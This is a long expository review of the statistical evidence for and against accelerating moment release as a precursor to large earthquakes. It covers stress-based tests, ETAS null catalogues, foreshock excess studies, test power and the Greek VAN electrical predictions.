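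Hardebeck and colleagues removed the bias by running two searches for each of nine mainshocks. One used only earthquakes where the calculated stress had risen by at least a minimum amount, and the other used earthquakes where it had changed by at least a minimum amount in either direction. Each search chose its own start year and its own minimum from 100 values. If acceleration is specific to areas of growing stress, adding earthquakes from other areas should usually raise C.

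| Mainshock | C, positive areas only | C, positive and negative areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairview Peak, 1954 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Borrego Mountain, 1968 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Superstition Hills, 1987 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Landers, 1992 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Northridge, 1994 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Hector Mine, 1999 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| San Simeon, 2003 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

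The stress-based region gave a lower C for three mainshocks, a higher one for five and the same for one. The average C was 0.55 in the positive areas and 0.43 in both kinds of area together. The Borrego Mountain and Northridge mainshocks no longer met the threshold of 0.7 when the search used only the positive areas.

Nine mainshocks are too few to exclude a small advantage. Hardebeck and colleagues also modelled each earthquake as uniform slip on a single plane, a simplification that may have put some areas in the wrong place. But Bowman and King had used the same simplification, and the advantage reported in 2006 disappeared in a fair comparison.

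The stress-based version was easier to test than the original because it specified where acceleration should not occur. It was much less useful for forecasting, because mapping the stress requires knowing which part of which fault will break. It also still had an adjustable setting, since researchers tuned the minimum stress instead of the radius.

### A fixed exponent and no aftershocks

Mignan and colleagues also fixed the exponent m at 0.3, the value Bufe and Varnes had favoured. This was a concession to critics, because it gave the fit less freedom to follow chance clusters. If accelerations before large earthquakes have this shape, fixing m should reduce the number of low C values more in synthetic catalogues than in the real one.

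When Hardebeck and colleagues repeated their comparison with m fixed at 0.3, very low C values became rarer in both the real catalogue and the ETAS catalogues, and the real catalogue still did not show significantly more AMR. In their original search, where m was free, the best exponents ranged from 0 to 0.8 rather than clustering near 0.3, even in windows with many earthquakes.

The data barely constrain m, so the scatter in m is not decisive on its own. For the Kern County earthquake, Guilhem and colleagues found that curves with exponents below 0.5 were almost the same. The comparison with the ETAS catalogues is better evidence, because any difficulty in measuring m affects the real and simulated earthquakes equally.

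Removing aftershocks, or declustering, also had a reasonable motive, since aftershocks of earlier earthquakes might hide a gradual acceleration in the background activity. Hardebeck and colleagues declustered the real catalogue and ten ETAS catalogues with a standard method, then repeated the search. Low C values became less common in both the real and synthetic catalogues, by similar amounts, and there was again no significant difference between them. They found no sign that aftershocks had been hiding an acceleration.

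Mignan and colleagues had declustered only the real catalogue, partly to make it comparable with random catalogues without clustering. This was a poor substitute for simulating clustered catalogues, because declustering is imperfect and each of their random catalogues, like those of 1998, had only one mainshock.

Declustering gives analysts another choice to make. Guilhem and colleagues note that researchers had reported AMR in both full and declustered catalogues, and that the two can give opposite results for the same earthquake. Some of the clustering it removes may also be part of how a large earthquake comes about. For example, a magnitude 6.1 earthquake at Joshua Tree preceded the Landers earthquake by two months. A researcher can test the declustered version by committing to one method in advance, but trying both enlarges the search.

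### Acceleration without a critical point

Mignan's own theory differed more from the 1998 paper. The Non-Critical Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Theory, published in 2008, assumes that background earthquakes occur at random, with a normal density outside the stress shadow and a lower density inside it. As the shadow shrinks, the cumulative total therefore rises at an increasing rate.

Mignan simulated catalogues with this acceleration built in and searched them for the lowest C. The search recovered the acceleration's start date and extent poorly. It gave a clear result only when the region was very active and the shadow nearly empty; otherwise, C became unstable. Mignan concluded that the method seemed inadequate for systematic forecasts.

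This is a serious objection to the 2008 tests, because a search that often misses a real acceleration cannot prove that none exists. But it applies equally to the evidence in favour of AMR. If C is a poor guide to acceleration, the eight low values from California, which were the main reason to believe in the pattern, were weak evidence for it.

Mignan therefore needed another way to choose the window. Under the theory, a region can be quieter than normal while its activity is rising, because earthquakes are returning to an area that had few, so quiescence and acceleration should occur in the same place and period. In *Relationship between accelerating seismicity and quiescence, two precursors to large earthquakes*, Mignan and Di Giovambattista (2009) applied this idea to the magnitude 6 Umbria-Marche earthquake of 1997 in Italy. They first located the quiet period with a separate algorithm,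 then found that the background earthquakes in that window accelerated.

Using one pattern to set the window for the other is an improvement because it stops the analyst from choosing the window that gives the best acceleration. But because both patterns come from the same earthquakes, a window selected for having few events in the middle will often appear to accelerate at the end, when activity returns to normal, whatever caused the lull. Measuring how often this happens would require running both steps on synthetic catalogues. Greenhough and colleagues also objected that the analysis still fitted curves to running totals.

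The method also depends on quiescence being a reliable sign of a coming earthquake, and the record at Parkfield in central California is discouraging. According to Guilhem and colleagues, Max Wyss and co-workers identified a quiet period there in 1990 and expected a magnitude 6 earthquake within two years, but it came 14 years later.

*Seismicity precursors to large earthquakes unified in a stress accumulation framework* (Mignan, 2012) extended the theory to still more patterns, including short bursts of foreshocks and "doughnuts", rings of activity around a quiet centre. Explaining all of them with one mechanism would count in the theory's favour. But because the theory allows so many patterns, forecasters who use it have to specify in advance which one they expect and where.

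Mignan also argued that AMR need not precede every large earthquake, because variations in regional stress can mask the loading of a single fault. *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus* adds that tests that average many sequences should show the acceleration more clearly if the critical-point theory is right. Under the non-critical theory, each sequence may look different, so averaging may smooth the pattern away.

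The Californian test did not average the curves, so it could still have detected an acceleration that occurred before only some of the mainshocks, unless such cases were rare. But allowing exceptions makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless its supporters can identify the exceptions beforehand. They could not yet do so in 2018, when Vallianatos and Chatzopoulos noted in *A Complexity View into the Physics of the Accelerating Seismic Release Hypothesis* that the non-critical theory still had no probabilistic model.

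Mignan's suggestion that the signal lies in small earthquakes is easier to check. It rests on a signal at L'Aquila that lasted less than two years, far shorter than many of the periods in the 1998 paper. Researchers can look for the same signal wherever a network records small earthquakes reliably, such as at Parkfield.

### Fixed windows in southern California

The grid search by Guilhem and colleagues shows how AMR would perform for someone who did not know where the next earthquake would be. They calculated C around points half a degree apart and assigned a C of 1 to any window with fewer than seven earthquakes.

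Guilhem and colleagues first applied the published windows for three mainshocks to the entire map. All three epicentres fell inside the main areas of low C, and few other places had low values. They found this encouraging because it meant a window tuned to one earthquake did not produce false alarms everywhere else. The low values at the epicentres were expected, since researchers had chosen the windows to produce them.

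They then used the same 30-year period, 200 km radius and minimum magnitude of 4.5 for all three. Thirty years was roughly the average period in the 1998 paper.

| Mainshock | Published window | Result with published window | Result with fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kern County, 1952 | 325 km, M 5.5+, from 1910 | Low-C area | No significantly low C |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 270 km, M 4.5+, from 1910 | Low-C area | No significantly low C |
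| Landers, 1992 | 125 km, M 4.5+, from 1970 | Low-C area | C of 0.6 to 0.7, lower elsewhere |

The Kern County result is the least reliable because the catalogue before 1950 is missing many earthquakes of magnitude 4.5. Improving records should have made activity appear to accelerate, but C was still not low.

Landers was a partial success, with a C just below the usual threshold. However, the lowest values on that map were near Loma Prieta, so a forecaster using it would have focused mainly on a place where a large earthquake had struck less than three years before.

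The same problem appeared in a longer series of maps, each covering 30 years, from 1935–1965 to 1975–2005. Changing the radius between 100 and 250 km made little difference to the broad pattern, but changing the period altered it greatly, because the pattern depended on whether large earthquakes fell early or late in the period. On the map for 1965–1995, for example, C was low across much of the south because the Superstition Hills, Landers and Northridge earthquakes had all struck in the second half of the period.

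The map for 1975–2005 had no significant areas of low C. In April 2010, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake struck northern Mexico, just south of the mapped area. Guilhem and colleagues judged that Loma Prieta was the only mainshock in the five years after any mapped period that was in a wide area of low C. This is hard to reconcile with the Loma Prieta result in the table, and suggests that the results depend heavily on the exact dates of the window.

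### Stress maps and the Parkfield cycle

Guilhem and colleagues compared their maps with a model that adds up the stress changes since 1812 from large earthquakes, the slow flow of hot rock below the faults after those earthquakes, and steady plate motion. Apart from changes caused by the largest earthquakes, the broad stress pattern shifted only modestly from one map to the next, whereas the pattern of C changed strongly.

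They then calculated C directly for areas of high and low stress, using earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 and above since 1950 and an imagined mainshock in June 2010. C was mostly between 0.7 and 1, both where stress had risen by at least 1 bar (about atmospheric pressure) and where it had fallen by at least 1 bar. The drop in stress was largely due to the Fort Tejon earthquake of 1857. If acceleration depended on stress, C should have differed between the two areas.

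One result did fit the theory. In the southern high-stress area, C fell below 0.6 for earthquakes where stress had risen by 30 bars or more, and the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake later struck there. But the fixed-window maps had shown no acceleration in that area.

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the stress model. Nobody knows how much stress the faults already carried in 1812, and many of them go several centuries between large earthquakes. The model also assigned high stress to a part of the San Andreas Fault that creeps steadily, which releases most of its stress. A mismatch could therefore come from errors in the stress model rather than a failure of AMR.

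Parkfield allowed a test that did not depend on the map. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck this short section of the San Andreas Fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934, 1966 and 2004, and modern instruments recorded the whole interval between the last two. Mignan, King and Bowman had proposed in 2007 that seismic activity should accelerate throughout the cycle between such earthquakes, most clearly toward its end.

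Guilhem and colleagues found no acceleration from 1967 to 2004 within 100 km of Parkfield, at any magnitude cutoff they tried. C was close to 1 at most distances. They included earthquakes down to magnitude 2, although the catalogue was complete to that magnitude only from 1980. C was lower in windows that began after 1990, but this was because those windows left out most of the aftershocks of the 1983 Coalinga earthquake and ended soon after the 2003 San Simeon earthquake.

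To reduce the influence of these neighbours, they repeated the search in narrow boxes along the fault, starting with one 40 km long and 10 km wide. C again stayed close to 1. It was lower for some shorter periods, but none showed conclusive acceleration. This is evidence against the idea that small earthquakes generally reveal AMR, and it comes from a fault where the theory should have had a good chance of working.

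Guilhem and colleagues also described a case where something like the predicted pattern occurs. Off Kamaishi in northeast Japan, a small patch of fault breaks repeatedly in earthquakes of about magnitude 4.9, while the fault around it slips without earthquakes. Small earthquakes close to the patch became more frequent before each of five repeats. A single patch under steady loading is the simple system the theory describes. In California, many faults load and relieve one another, and Guilhem and colleagues suggested that the pattern may not hold there.

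### AMR research after 2010

Interest in AMR declined but did not disappear. Mignan counted 86 articles on the subject from 1988 to 2010 and another 15 from 2011 to 2018, a drop from nearly four a year to about two. Some of the later articles, including the one by Guilhem and colleagues, were critical of AMR. Mignan divided the field's history into early work, a period in which the critical-point theory dominated, and a final period in which researchers went in different directions. The critical-point theory was the assumption or conclusion of 58% of the articles up to 2010, but only 20% of those after.

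Researchers in Italy developed a revised version called R-AMR. De Santis, Abbattista and colleagues (2019), in *Geosystemics View of Earthquakes*, multiplied each earthquake's contribution to the Benioff strain by a factor that falls with distance R from the centre of the region. In its simplest form the factor is 1/R, with R in kilometres, so an earthquake 10 km from the centre counts ten times as much as an equal one 100 km away. This addresses one weakness of the original method, in which a distant cluster could change the curve abruptly when the circle grew to include it.

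De Santis and colleagues applied the method to earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above before two Italian mainshocks of about magnitude 6. They reported a C of 0.27 for L'Aquila in 2009 and 0.46 for Emilia in 2012, with a clear acceleration beginning about a year and a half before each. Their data ended well before the mainshocks, so the final foreshocks could not have produced the curve. They also cited an earlier study in which R-AMR gave no false alarm during a swarm, a burst of earthquakes without a mainshock.

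However, they centred the analysis on earthquakes that had already happened and did not run it on synthetic catalogues. They had also changed the weighting and the magnitude cutoff since the earlier study. They found no acceleration before the magnitude 6 Amatrice earthquake of August 2016.

The L'Aquila result also conflicts with Mignan's account of the same earthquake. Mignan needed shocks below magnitude 3.4 to obtain a significant signal, while De Santis and colleagues found a clear one using only shocks of magnitude 4 or above. The methods differ, so the results could both be correct, but they make it hard to tell which earthquakes are supposed to form the precursor. De Santis and colleagues acknowledged that the methods in their paper met only the first two steps of a five-step protocol for earthquake prediction. They had proposed a physical model and defined the anomaly, but had not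 converted the anomaly into probabilities, tested those probabilities over a period of time, or reported successes alongside misses and false alarms.

Vallianatos and Chatzopoulos later derived an accelerating power law from energy conservation and a generalised form of entropy. Their single formula covers earthquake counts, Benioff strain and total energy. They acknowledged that most applications of the hypothesis had been retrospective and that very few attempts at prediction had succeeded.

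Brox's *Seismic Activation Modeling with Statistical Physics* (2025) tried to reconcile two older theories, one based on gradual damage to the fault and the other on a critical point. The first gives an exponent of 1/3 and the second 1/4, a difference far smaller than the scatter in the published Californian values. Brox mentions the criticism by Hardebeck and colleagues but does not test the theory on earthquake data. He suggests looking instead for changes in the speed of seismic waves before a mainshock, and acknowledges that nobody has yet used such models to predict when a mainshock will occur.

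## Can a clustered null catalogue give the wrong verdict?

The case against accelerating moment release (AMR) depends on how well the ETAS model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, imitates a California without precursors. The real catalogue stood out from unclustered simulations but not from the ETAS ones. That verdict could be wrong if the ETAS catalogues contained too little or too much clustering.

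### Two opposite errors

A null with too little clustering lets false signals through, which is why, under Michael's rule, a pass against one is inconclusive.

Too much clustering in the null catalogues hides real signals, and the precursor itself can cause the excess. Analysts usually set the parameters by fitting the model to the real catalogue, and ETAS includes only background and triggered earthquakes. Suppose slow slip on a fault sets off a burst of small earthquakes before each large one. Because the model doesn't include slow slip, the burst is counted as triggered, which raises the estimated productivity. The simulated catalogues then have more bursts before their own mainshocks, so the real bursts look less unusual.

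Suppose a catalogue contains 400 background earthquakes, 500 ordinary aftershocks and 100 precursory shocks. Without the precursory shocks, 500 of 900 earthquakes are aftershocks, so the branching ratio is 0.56. If the fit counts the precursory shocks as aftershocks too, the ratio rises to 0.60, and the average family, including its background earthquake, grows from 2.25 to 2.5 earthquakes. The null catalogues then reproduce only part of the precursory signal, because the model spreads the extra triggering over the whole catalogue, whereas the real precursory shocks all came just before mainshocks. The test would probably still detect a strong signal but might miss a weak one.

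Leaving the periods before large earthquakes out of the fit would keep the null from absorbing any real precursory signal, but it would also make the null too weakly clustered, because those periods include ordinary bursts that happened to trigger a large shock. Hardebeck and colleagues compromised by matching their simulations to average aftershock rates, not to the activity before large earthquakes.

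### Acceleration at plate boundaries

Seismologists' fullest debate about these errors concerns foreshocks. In *The long precursory phase of most large interplate earthquakes*, Bouchon, Durand and colleagues (2013) studied 62 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more around the North Pacific between 1999 and 2011, half at the boundary between two plates and half inside a plate. The researchers expected more foreshocks at the boundaries, where slow slip is common.

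The study counted earthquakes within 50 km of each epicentre and compared the six months before the mainshock with 1,000 random sequences of the same number of events. In 67% of the plate-boundary cases, the acceleration had a probability above 70% of not being due to chance, compared with 23% of the cases inside plates. The threshold is lenient, since about 30% of random sequences should pass it. But 67% is well above 30%, and only 23% of the plate-boundary sequences passed in an earlier six-month period that ended half a year before the mainshock.

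Bouchon and colleagues also plotted the moment released before 25 of the 31 plate-boundary earthquakes, using windows that ranged from one day to one year. They acknowledged, citing Hardebeck and colleagues, that varying the windows could create the pattern, so they averaged all 31 sequences over the same period, a procedure called stacking. The average rate was nearly constant until about two months before the mainshock, then rose slightly, rising faster in the last 20 days and faster still in the last two days.

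Stacking removes the choice of window, but it produces acceleration from ordinary triggering, as Felzer, Page and Michael (2015) objected in *Artificial seismic acceleration*. Felzer and Michael had also co-written the 2008 AMR study. By Omori's law, an earthquake has roughly as many aftershocks between days 10 and 100 as between days 1 and 10. The delays between foreshocks and the larger earthquakes they trigger follow the same law. If an analyst aligns many such pairs by the date of the larger shock, the average daily rate of foreshocks is about ten times as high between 10 days and 1 day before it as between 100 and 10 days before it. The stack accelerates smoothly even if every mainshock had only one foreshock and no individual sequence accelerated.

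Researchers disagree about how much acceleration triggering should produce. Bouchon and colleagues simulated all 62 sequences with ETAS and found that clustering contributed little. They also picked one earlier earthquake from each sequence, at least three months before the mainshock, and found very little acceleration in the stacked activity before these earthquakes. But Page, Felzer and Michael (2014), in *Foreshocks Are Not Predictive of Future Earthquake Size*, found that the ETAS simulations underestimated the acceleration that triggering produces, and that the catalogues were missing earthquakes at magnitudes where Bouchon's group had assumed them complete. If they are right, the null had too little clustering.

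Felzer and colleagues accepted that the plate-boundary earthquakes had significantly more foreshocks than the others, but disputed that the foreshocks indicated large earthquakes in particular. If foreshocks are ordinary earthquakes that trigger something bigger, foreshock activity should be similar before a magnitude 4 and a magnitude 7, but if slow slip prepares the rupture, it might be stronger before larger earthquakes. Page and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the reported difference between large and smaller mainshocks was not statistically significant.

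Bouchon and colleagues also argued from distance. In subduction zones, where one plate slides under another, the last recorded shock before the mainshock struck on average about 25 km from where the mainshock began. These last shocks had an average magnitude of 2.6, which implies a rupture about 250 metres across and should be too small to directly trigger an earthquake 25 km away. But some of them may have been unrelated background earthquakes, since a point placed at random in a circle of radius 50 km lies on average 33 km from the centre. The distances are evidence against direct triggering in those cases, but only weak evidence for slow slip.

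### Do real catalogues have too many foreshocks?

Lippiello, Godano and de Arcangelis (2019), in *The Relevance of Foreshocks in Earthquake Triggering*, compared ETAS with catalogues from southern California, northern California, Italy and Japan. They counted earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above in the 12 hours before and after each mainshock, within 2 to 10 km depending on the region. When they adjusted the model to give the right number of aftershocks, it always gave too few foreshocks.

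Missing earthquakes may have caused the shortage of foreshocks, because the vibrations from a large shock hide smaller shocks that follow it. If the catalogue lacks many early aftershocks, a model matched to the recorded number will trigger too few earthquakes, including foreshocks. Lippiello and colleagues therefore simulated more aftershocks and deleted those that a network would probably have missed. This raised the ratio of foreshocks to aftershocks, but not enough. Adding more incompleteness did not close the gap, because the deletions also removed some small foreshocks that fell between an earlier foreshock and the mainshock.

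They then built a model called ETAFS, which adds an extra group of smaller shocks before each earthquake. It reproduced the foreshock counts, but they had chosen its foreshock parameters to do that. Unlike ETAS, it also matched the data in placing foreshocks and aftershocks at similar distances from the mainshock, but they had given both groups the same spatial pattern. These fits show that an added precursor could account for the data, but they don't show that one exists.

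Seif, Zechar and colleagues, including the AMR proponent Mignan, also found an excess in *Foreshocks and Their Potential Deviation from General Seismicity* (2019). They studied southern California from 1981 to 2014 and simulated 1,000 ETAS catalogues. For each mainshock, they calculated how often the model produced at least as many foreshocks as actually occurred, then combined the logarithms of these probabilities across mainshocks. They repeated the test for four ranges of mainshock magnitude, four minimum foreshock magnitudes and eight windows of time and distance.

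Of the 128 tests, 110 rejected ETAS at the 5% level, against about six expected by chance. But the tests overlap heavily, because the wider windows contain the narrower ones and 32 of the tests used the same six mainshocks of magnitude 6 or more. The 110 rejections are therefore much weaker evidence than 110 independent rejections would be. The estimated excess before those six mainshocks was between 1 and 12 foreshocks of magnitude 2.5 or more per mainshock.

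*Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* used a catalogue of 171,296 earthquakes of magnitude 1 or more in southern California from 2008 to 2017. After removing aftershocks, the researchers counted all remaining earthquakes in the region over a few days before each mainshock and compared the counts with those in 1,000 randomly chosen windows. With three-day windows, the counts before 10 of 89 mainshocks reached the level that only 5% of the random windows exceeded.

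If the 89 results were independent, 10 or more would reach that level by chance a little over 1% of the time. But mainshocks a day or two apart share much of the same window, and the study tried eight window lengths. Random windows are also a weak null, since clustering alone raises activity before an earthquake. ETAS catalogues are the more relevant comparison, and they showed a smaller increase, but there were only ten, too few for a ranking to reach the 5% level.

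The increase nearly disappeared in a less detailed catalogue, which covered about 40 years and included only earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 and above. In that catalogue, 6% of mainshocks reached the 5% level and 4 of 421 exceeded the 1% level. The researchers attributed the difference to the missing small earthquakes. This is plausible, but Lippiello and colleagues found their excess with a minimum magnitude of 2 and Seif and colleagues with 2.5 and above, so the studies disagree on which earthquakes show the excess.

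Zhuang and Sornette reviewed the dispute in July 2026 and favored ordinary triggering as the explanation. Sornette had co-written the 1998 AMR paper. They argue that reports of an excess, including those by Bouchon's and Lippiello's groups, appear sensitive to factors such as fitting ETAS to quiet periods, the minimum magnitude, the treatment of missing aftershocks, and poorly known parameters for triggering at short times and distances. They warn against testing with simulations in which earthquakes cluster too weakly.

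Zhuang and Sornette's criticism fits the dispute over Bouchon's simulations well. It is less decisive against the 2019 study by Lippiello and colleagues, who modelled the missing aftershocks and tried a wide range of parameters. Zhuang and Sornette did not rerun that analysis. They cited Zhuang's earlier work to support their point.

Even the number of foreshocks in a catalogue depends on the method used to find them. Im and Avouac (2023) cite an analysis in which more than 20% of Californian earthquakes above magnitude 4 had foreshocks, but note that other researchers dispute the proportion. Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, examined a common way of sorting earthquakes into clusters. It links two earthquakes if the quantity

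(time between them) × (distance between them)^D × 10^(−bm)

is small enough. Here D describes how epicentres spread over the map, b is the Gutenberg-Richter slope, and m is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake. Using that magnitude suits aftershocks, because a large first shock can then collect later ones from a wide area. But a small foreshock collects very little. Prabowo and colleagues therefore also tried the magnitude of the later earthquake. With b = 1, this makes the quantity 1,000 times smaller for a magnitude 3 shock before a magnitude 6, so the method links the pair much more readily.

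They tested both versions on 1,000 ETAS and 1,000 ETAFS catalogues, in which they knew every true foreshock. The usual version missed foreshocks among small earthquakes in both kinds of catalogue, and the reversed version missed fewer. The two performed similarly for larger earthquakes. In the real southern Californian catalogue, the reversed version found up to 30–40% more foreshocks in some magnitude ranges.

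Those extra foreshocks are not evidence for or against a precursor, because the undercount also occurred in catalogues without one. If an analyst sorts the real and simulated earthquakes in the same way, both counts tend to be too low. The comparison is misleading if the analyst sorts only the real catalogue and takes the simulated foreshocks from the model's own record. Seif and colleagues applied the same definitions to the real and simulated earthquakes, and found an excess with simple windows as well as with the usual linking method.

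Even if this excess is real, it gives AMR little support. Under ETAFS, a magnitude 7 earthquake has on average fewer than eight foreshocks above magnitude 2 within 10 km on the day before it. If b is 1, an average of fewer than 0.08 of those would exceed magnitude 4, the minimum in the Californian AMR test. AMR also proposes a build-up over years across hundreds of kilometres, not a few tiny shocks in the last hours or days.

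### Which ETAS settings matter?

Lippiello and colleagues found that α, which sets how steeply aftershock numbers rise with magnitude, affects the ratio of foreshocks to aftershocks more than any other setting does. It is also hard to estimate. Seif and colleagues fitted southern California's earthquakes twice, once with α free and once with α fixed at the value where aftershock numbers rise with magnitude as fast as earthquakes become rarer. The table shows the average number of direct aftershocks of magnitude 2.5 or more that each fit implies.

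| Magnitude of the triggering earthquake | α free | α fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 6 | 24 | 200 |
| 7 | 75 | 2,300 |

Both columns come from the same catalogue. A magnitude 2.5 earthquake triggers 12 times as many others with α free as with α fixed, so small shocks should lead to a larger one much more often. Seif and colleagues used the fixed version for their foreshock test because it matched aftershock counts better, but it probably also made small foreshocks rarer in the simulations and so made an excess in the real catalogue easier to find. The two versions agree at about magnitude 4.4, so the choice matters less for an AMR search that starts at magnitude 4. Hardebeck and colleagues had also fixed α this way.

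The free estimate is probably too low partly because of missing aftershocks. The smallest earthquake that a network can detect after a large one falls with time, and Lippiello and colleagues describe this with the formula

M_min = M − ψ log₁₀ τ − Δ,

where M is the magnitude of the large earthquake, τ is the time since it in seconds, and ψ and Δ are both close to 1. After a magnitude 6, the limit would be about magnitude 3 at 100 seconds and magnitude 1 at just under three hours. The largest earthquakes therefore lose the most aftershocks, and a fit to the recorded ones makes them seem less productive than they are.

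Analysts can model the changing limit, but *ETAS-positive*, a conference abstract on aftershock forecasting, warns that more than one such model will fit and that each adds its own bias. *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* says that if analysts instead use only a small, well-recorded region and period, one or two sequences can dominate the estimates, which may not represent long-term behaviour.

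The background rate also varies, being higher along active faults and rising temporarily when fluids or slow slip set off a swarm. Seif and colleagues found that some mainshocks of magnitude 4.5 to 5 had more aftershocks than their model predicted, and that many of these mainshocks were near geothermal areas known for swarms. A null with a constant background contains no swarms. If a swarm ends in a large earthquake, its earlier shocks will look like an excess of foreshocks, even though similar swarms may often end without a large earthquake.

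Letting the background or the triggering vary freely over time would fix this but risk absorption, because the model could then fit every burst before a mainshock. Seif and colleagues warned of this risk because their model already had seven parameters and few foreshocks to fit.

The parameters of even a well-chosen model are uncertain. If every simulation uses the best-fitting set, the simulated results will vary too little, and the real catalogue will look more unusual than it is. The analyst can instead draw a different set of plausible parameters for each simulated catalogue, or repeat the test across the plausible range and see whether the verdict changes.

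### Checking a null before relying on it

A sensible check compares the simulated and real catalogues on features that matter to the test but are not the proposed signal. Aftershock counts suit a foreshock test because the null hypothesis is that the same triggering produces both foreshocks and aftershocks. Seif and colleagues compared these counts before they looked at foreshocks. In southern California, the version of the model with α fixed matched the aftershock counts in 77% of their combinations of magnitude and window, compared with 44% for the version with α free and 43% for one whose parameters varied from place to place.

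In Italy, neither version of the model that Seif's group tried matched more than 42% of the combinations. In northern California, the better version matched 55%. The group therefore did not test foreshocks in either region. Lippiello and colleagues reported an excess of foreshocks in both regions, after matching the average number of aftershocks over 12 hours. Seif's group checked periods of three and ten days and distances of up to 40 km, so a model could pass the 12-hour check and still fail the longer one.

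As another check, Zhuang and Sornette suggest scoring the model's forecasts on the real catalogue and on catalogues that the model generated. If the model were correct, the real score would look like one of the simulated scores. A noticeably better score on the real catalogue means that real earthquakes are more orderly than the simulated ones, perhaps because they follow faults that the model leaves out. A worse score also points to an error in the model.

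For AMR, the checks should cover the features that shape the strain curve: the number and size of bursts, how closely they cluster in space, and how often a large earthquake occurs during a burst. The analyst should settle on the null before seeing the result of the main test, because adjusting α until the precursor appears or disappears would move the tuning from the search window to the null.

### How large a signal could the test miss?

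A good null can still fail to reveal a real precursor if there are too few mainshocks. The chance that a test detects a real signal of a given size is its power. With 42 real mainshocks and about 760 from one version of ETAS, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that Hardebeck and colleagues used needs a gap of approximately

D = √[(ln 20 / 2) × (42 + 760) / (42 × 760)] ≈ 0.19.

A gap of 0.19 among 42 mainshocks means that about eight more of them have low C values than the simulations predict. Even an unlimited number of simulations would reduce the gap only from 0.194 to 0.189. Reducing it to 0.10 would require about 150 real mainshocks, which would take about 200 years to collect at California's recent rate.

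More than eight mainshocks would have to have a real precursor to produce eight extra low values of C, because some of them would have had a low C anyway. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of mainshocks in the null have a C below some low value, and that a real precursor always brings C below it. About 13 of 42 mainshocks would be below that value by chance, and the test would require at least 21 below it.

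| Mainshocks with a real precursor | Expected number with low C | Chance of reaching 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 42 | 17 | 9% |
| 12 of 42 | 21 | 57% |
| 18 of 42 | 25 | 99% |

The actual test uses every value of C, so its power would be somewhat higher, but it could still easily miss a precursor that occurred before one large earthquake in seven. The original score of eight out of eight had suggested a precursor before nearly all large earthquakes. The test would be very unlikely to miss a precursor that common, provided that the search gave those mainshocks low C values.

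The failure to reject ETAS therefore means the Californian data gave no good reason to add a precursor to ordinary clustering. It also counts strongly against a precursor that regularly produces low C values. It does not prove that ETAS is correct or that no large earthquake has a build-up. A supporter of a rarer precursor would need other evidence, because the possibility that the test missed such a precursor is not evidence that it exists.

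The table assumes that a real precursor always produces a low C, but Mignan's simulations showed that the search often recovers a real acceleration poorly. To measure the power properly, an analyst can plant an artificial signal:

1. Simulate many ETAS catalogues and choose a fraction of the mainshocks in each.
2. Add earthquakes before those mainshocks so that the strain accelerates by a specified amount over a specified area and period.
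3. Run the full search and significance test on every catalogue, exactly as on the real one.
4. Record the share of catalogues in which the test detects the signal. This share is the power.
5. Repeat with stronger and weaker signals, and with more and fewer affected mainshocks.

Seif and colleagues measured how reliably their test detects extra foreshocks by adding a fixed number to one of two simulated samples and repeating the comparison 1,000 times. With 12 mainshocks, the test always detected five extra foreshocks per mainshock, but detected two extra only 58% of the time.

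Planting can also measure absorption. The analyst adds the signal to a simulated catalogue, fits ETAS to the result as if it were real data, and uses the new fit to generate the null. If the test detects the planted signal less often against this null than against one generated with the original parameters, the difference is the power lost to absorption.

The result applies only to the kind of signal planted. For example, a search that reliably finds a 20-year acceleration in earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above may have almost no chance of detecting a few magnitude 2 shocks on the final day.

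## Have other proposed earthquake precursors failed the same way?

Their failures are only partly the same. Supporters of electrical precursors in Greece and radon precursors in Italy could adjust their rules after the earthquakes, much as AMR researchers could. In work on b-values, satellite positions and quiet periods, the main problems were clustering, measurement errors and the rules for selecting mainshocks. Using the same search window for every earthquake does not fix those problems.

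### Electrical signals in Greece

Starting in 1981, three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, reported low-frequency electric signals before Greek earthquakes. Their method is called VAN, after their initials. They once described the match between signals and earthquakes as one-to-one. Between January 1987 and November 1989 they issued 32 predictions, nearly all with a magnitude as well as a place.

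The VAN group issued these predictions in advance, so it could not tune them to the outcome, but it had not fixed the rules for scoring them. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, found several versions of these rules in the group's own publications. An earthquake could count as a success within 30 or 120 km and within 11 or 22 days. The rules also varied in the magnitude range (five options), the definition of the region (two), and the way of applying the magnitude tolerance (two). Mulargia and Gasperini tried all 80 combinations on the 29 predictions they could use.

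The number of successes depended heavily on the rules for counting them. With no extra magnitude limit, one prediction out of 29 was correct within 11 days and 30 km, but 28 were correct within 22 days and 120 km. None of the 80 combinations of rules did significantly better than chance, and the lowest p-value was 0.17.

Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996), in *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, replied that this test could reject even a perfect method. One reason was that it ignored place and magnitude when it estimated how often a prediction would succeed by luck. The arithmetic supports them. The test took the number of successes expected by chance to be

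(predictions × earthquakes × length of the time window) / (length of the record).

Under the loosest rules, the number of successes expected by chance is 29 × 547 × 22 / 1,065, or about 328. Only 29 successes were possible, so even a perfect score would have had a p-value of 1.

A good method could have passed under the stricter rules. The p-value of 0.17 came from 18 predictions and four earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, with two successes against 0.74 expected by chance. Three successes would have given a p-value of 0.04. But this calculation also ignored location. Varotsos and colleagues estimated that including it would make a chance success less than a tenth as likely. If the expected number of successes fell to 0.074, two successes would have a p-value of about 0.003, although that would be the best of 80 results.

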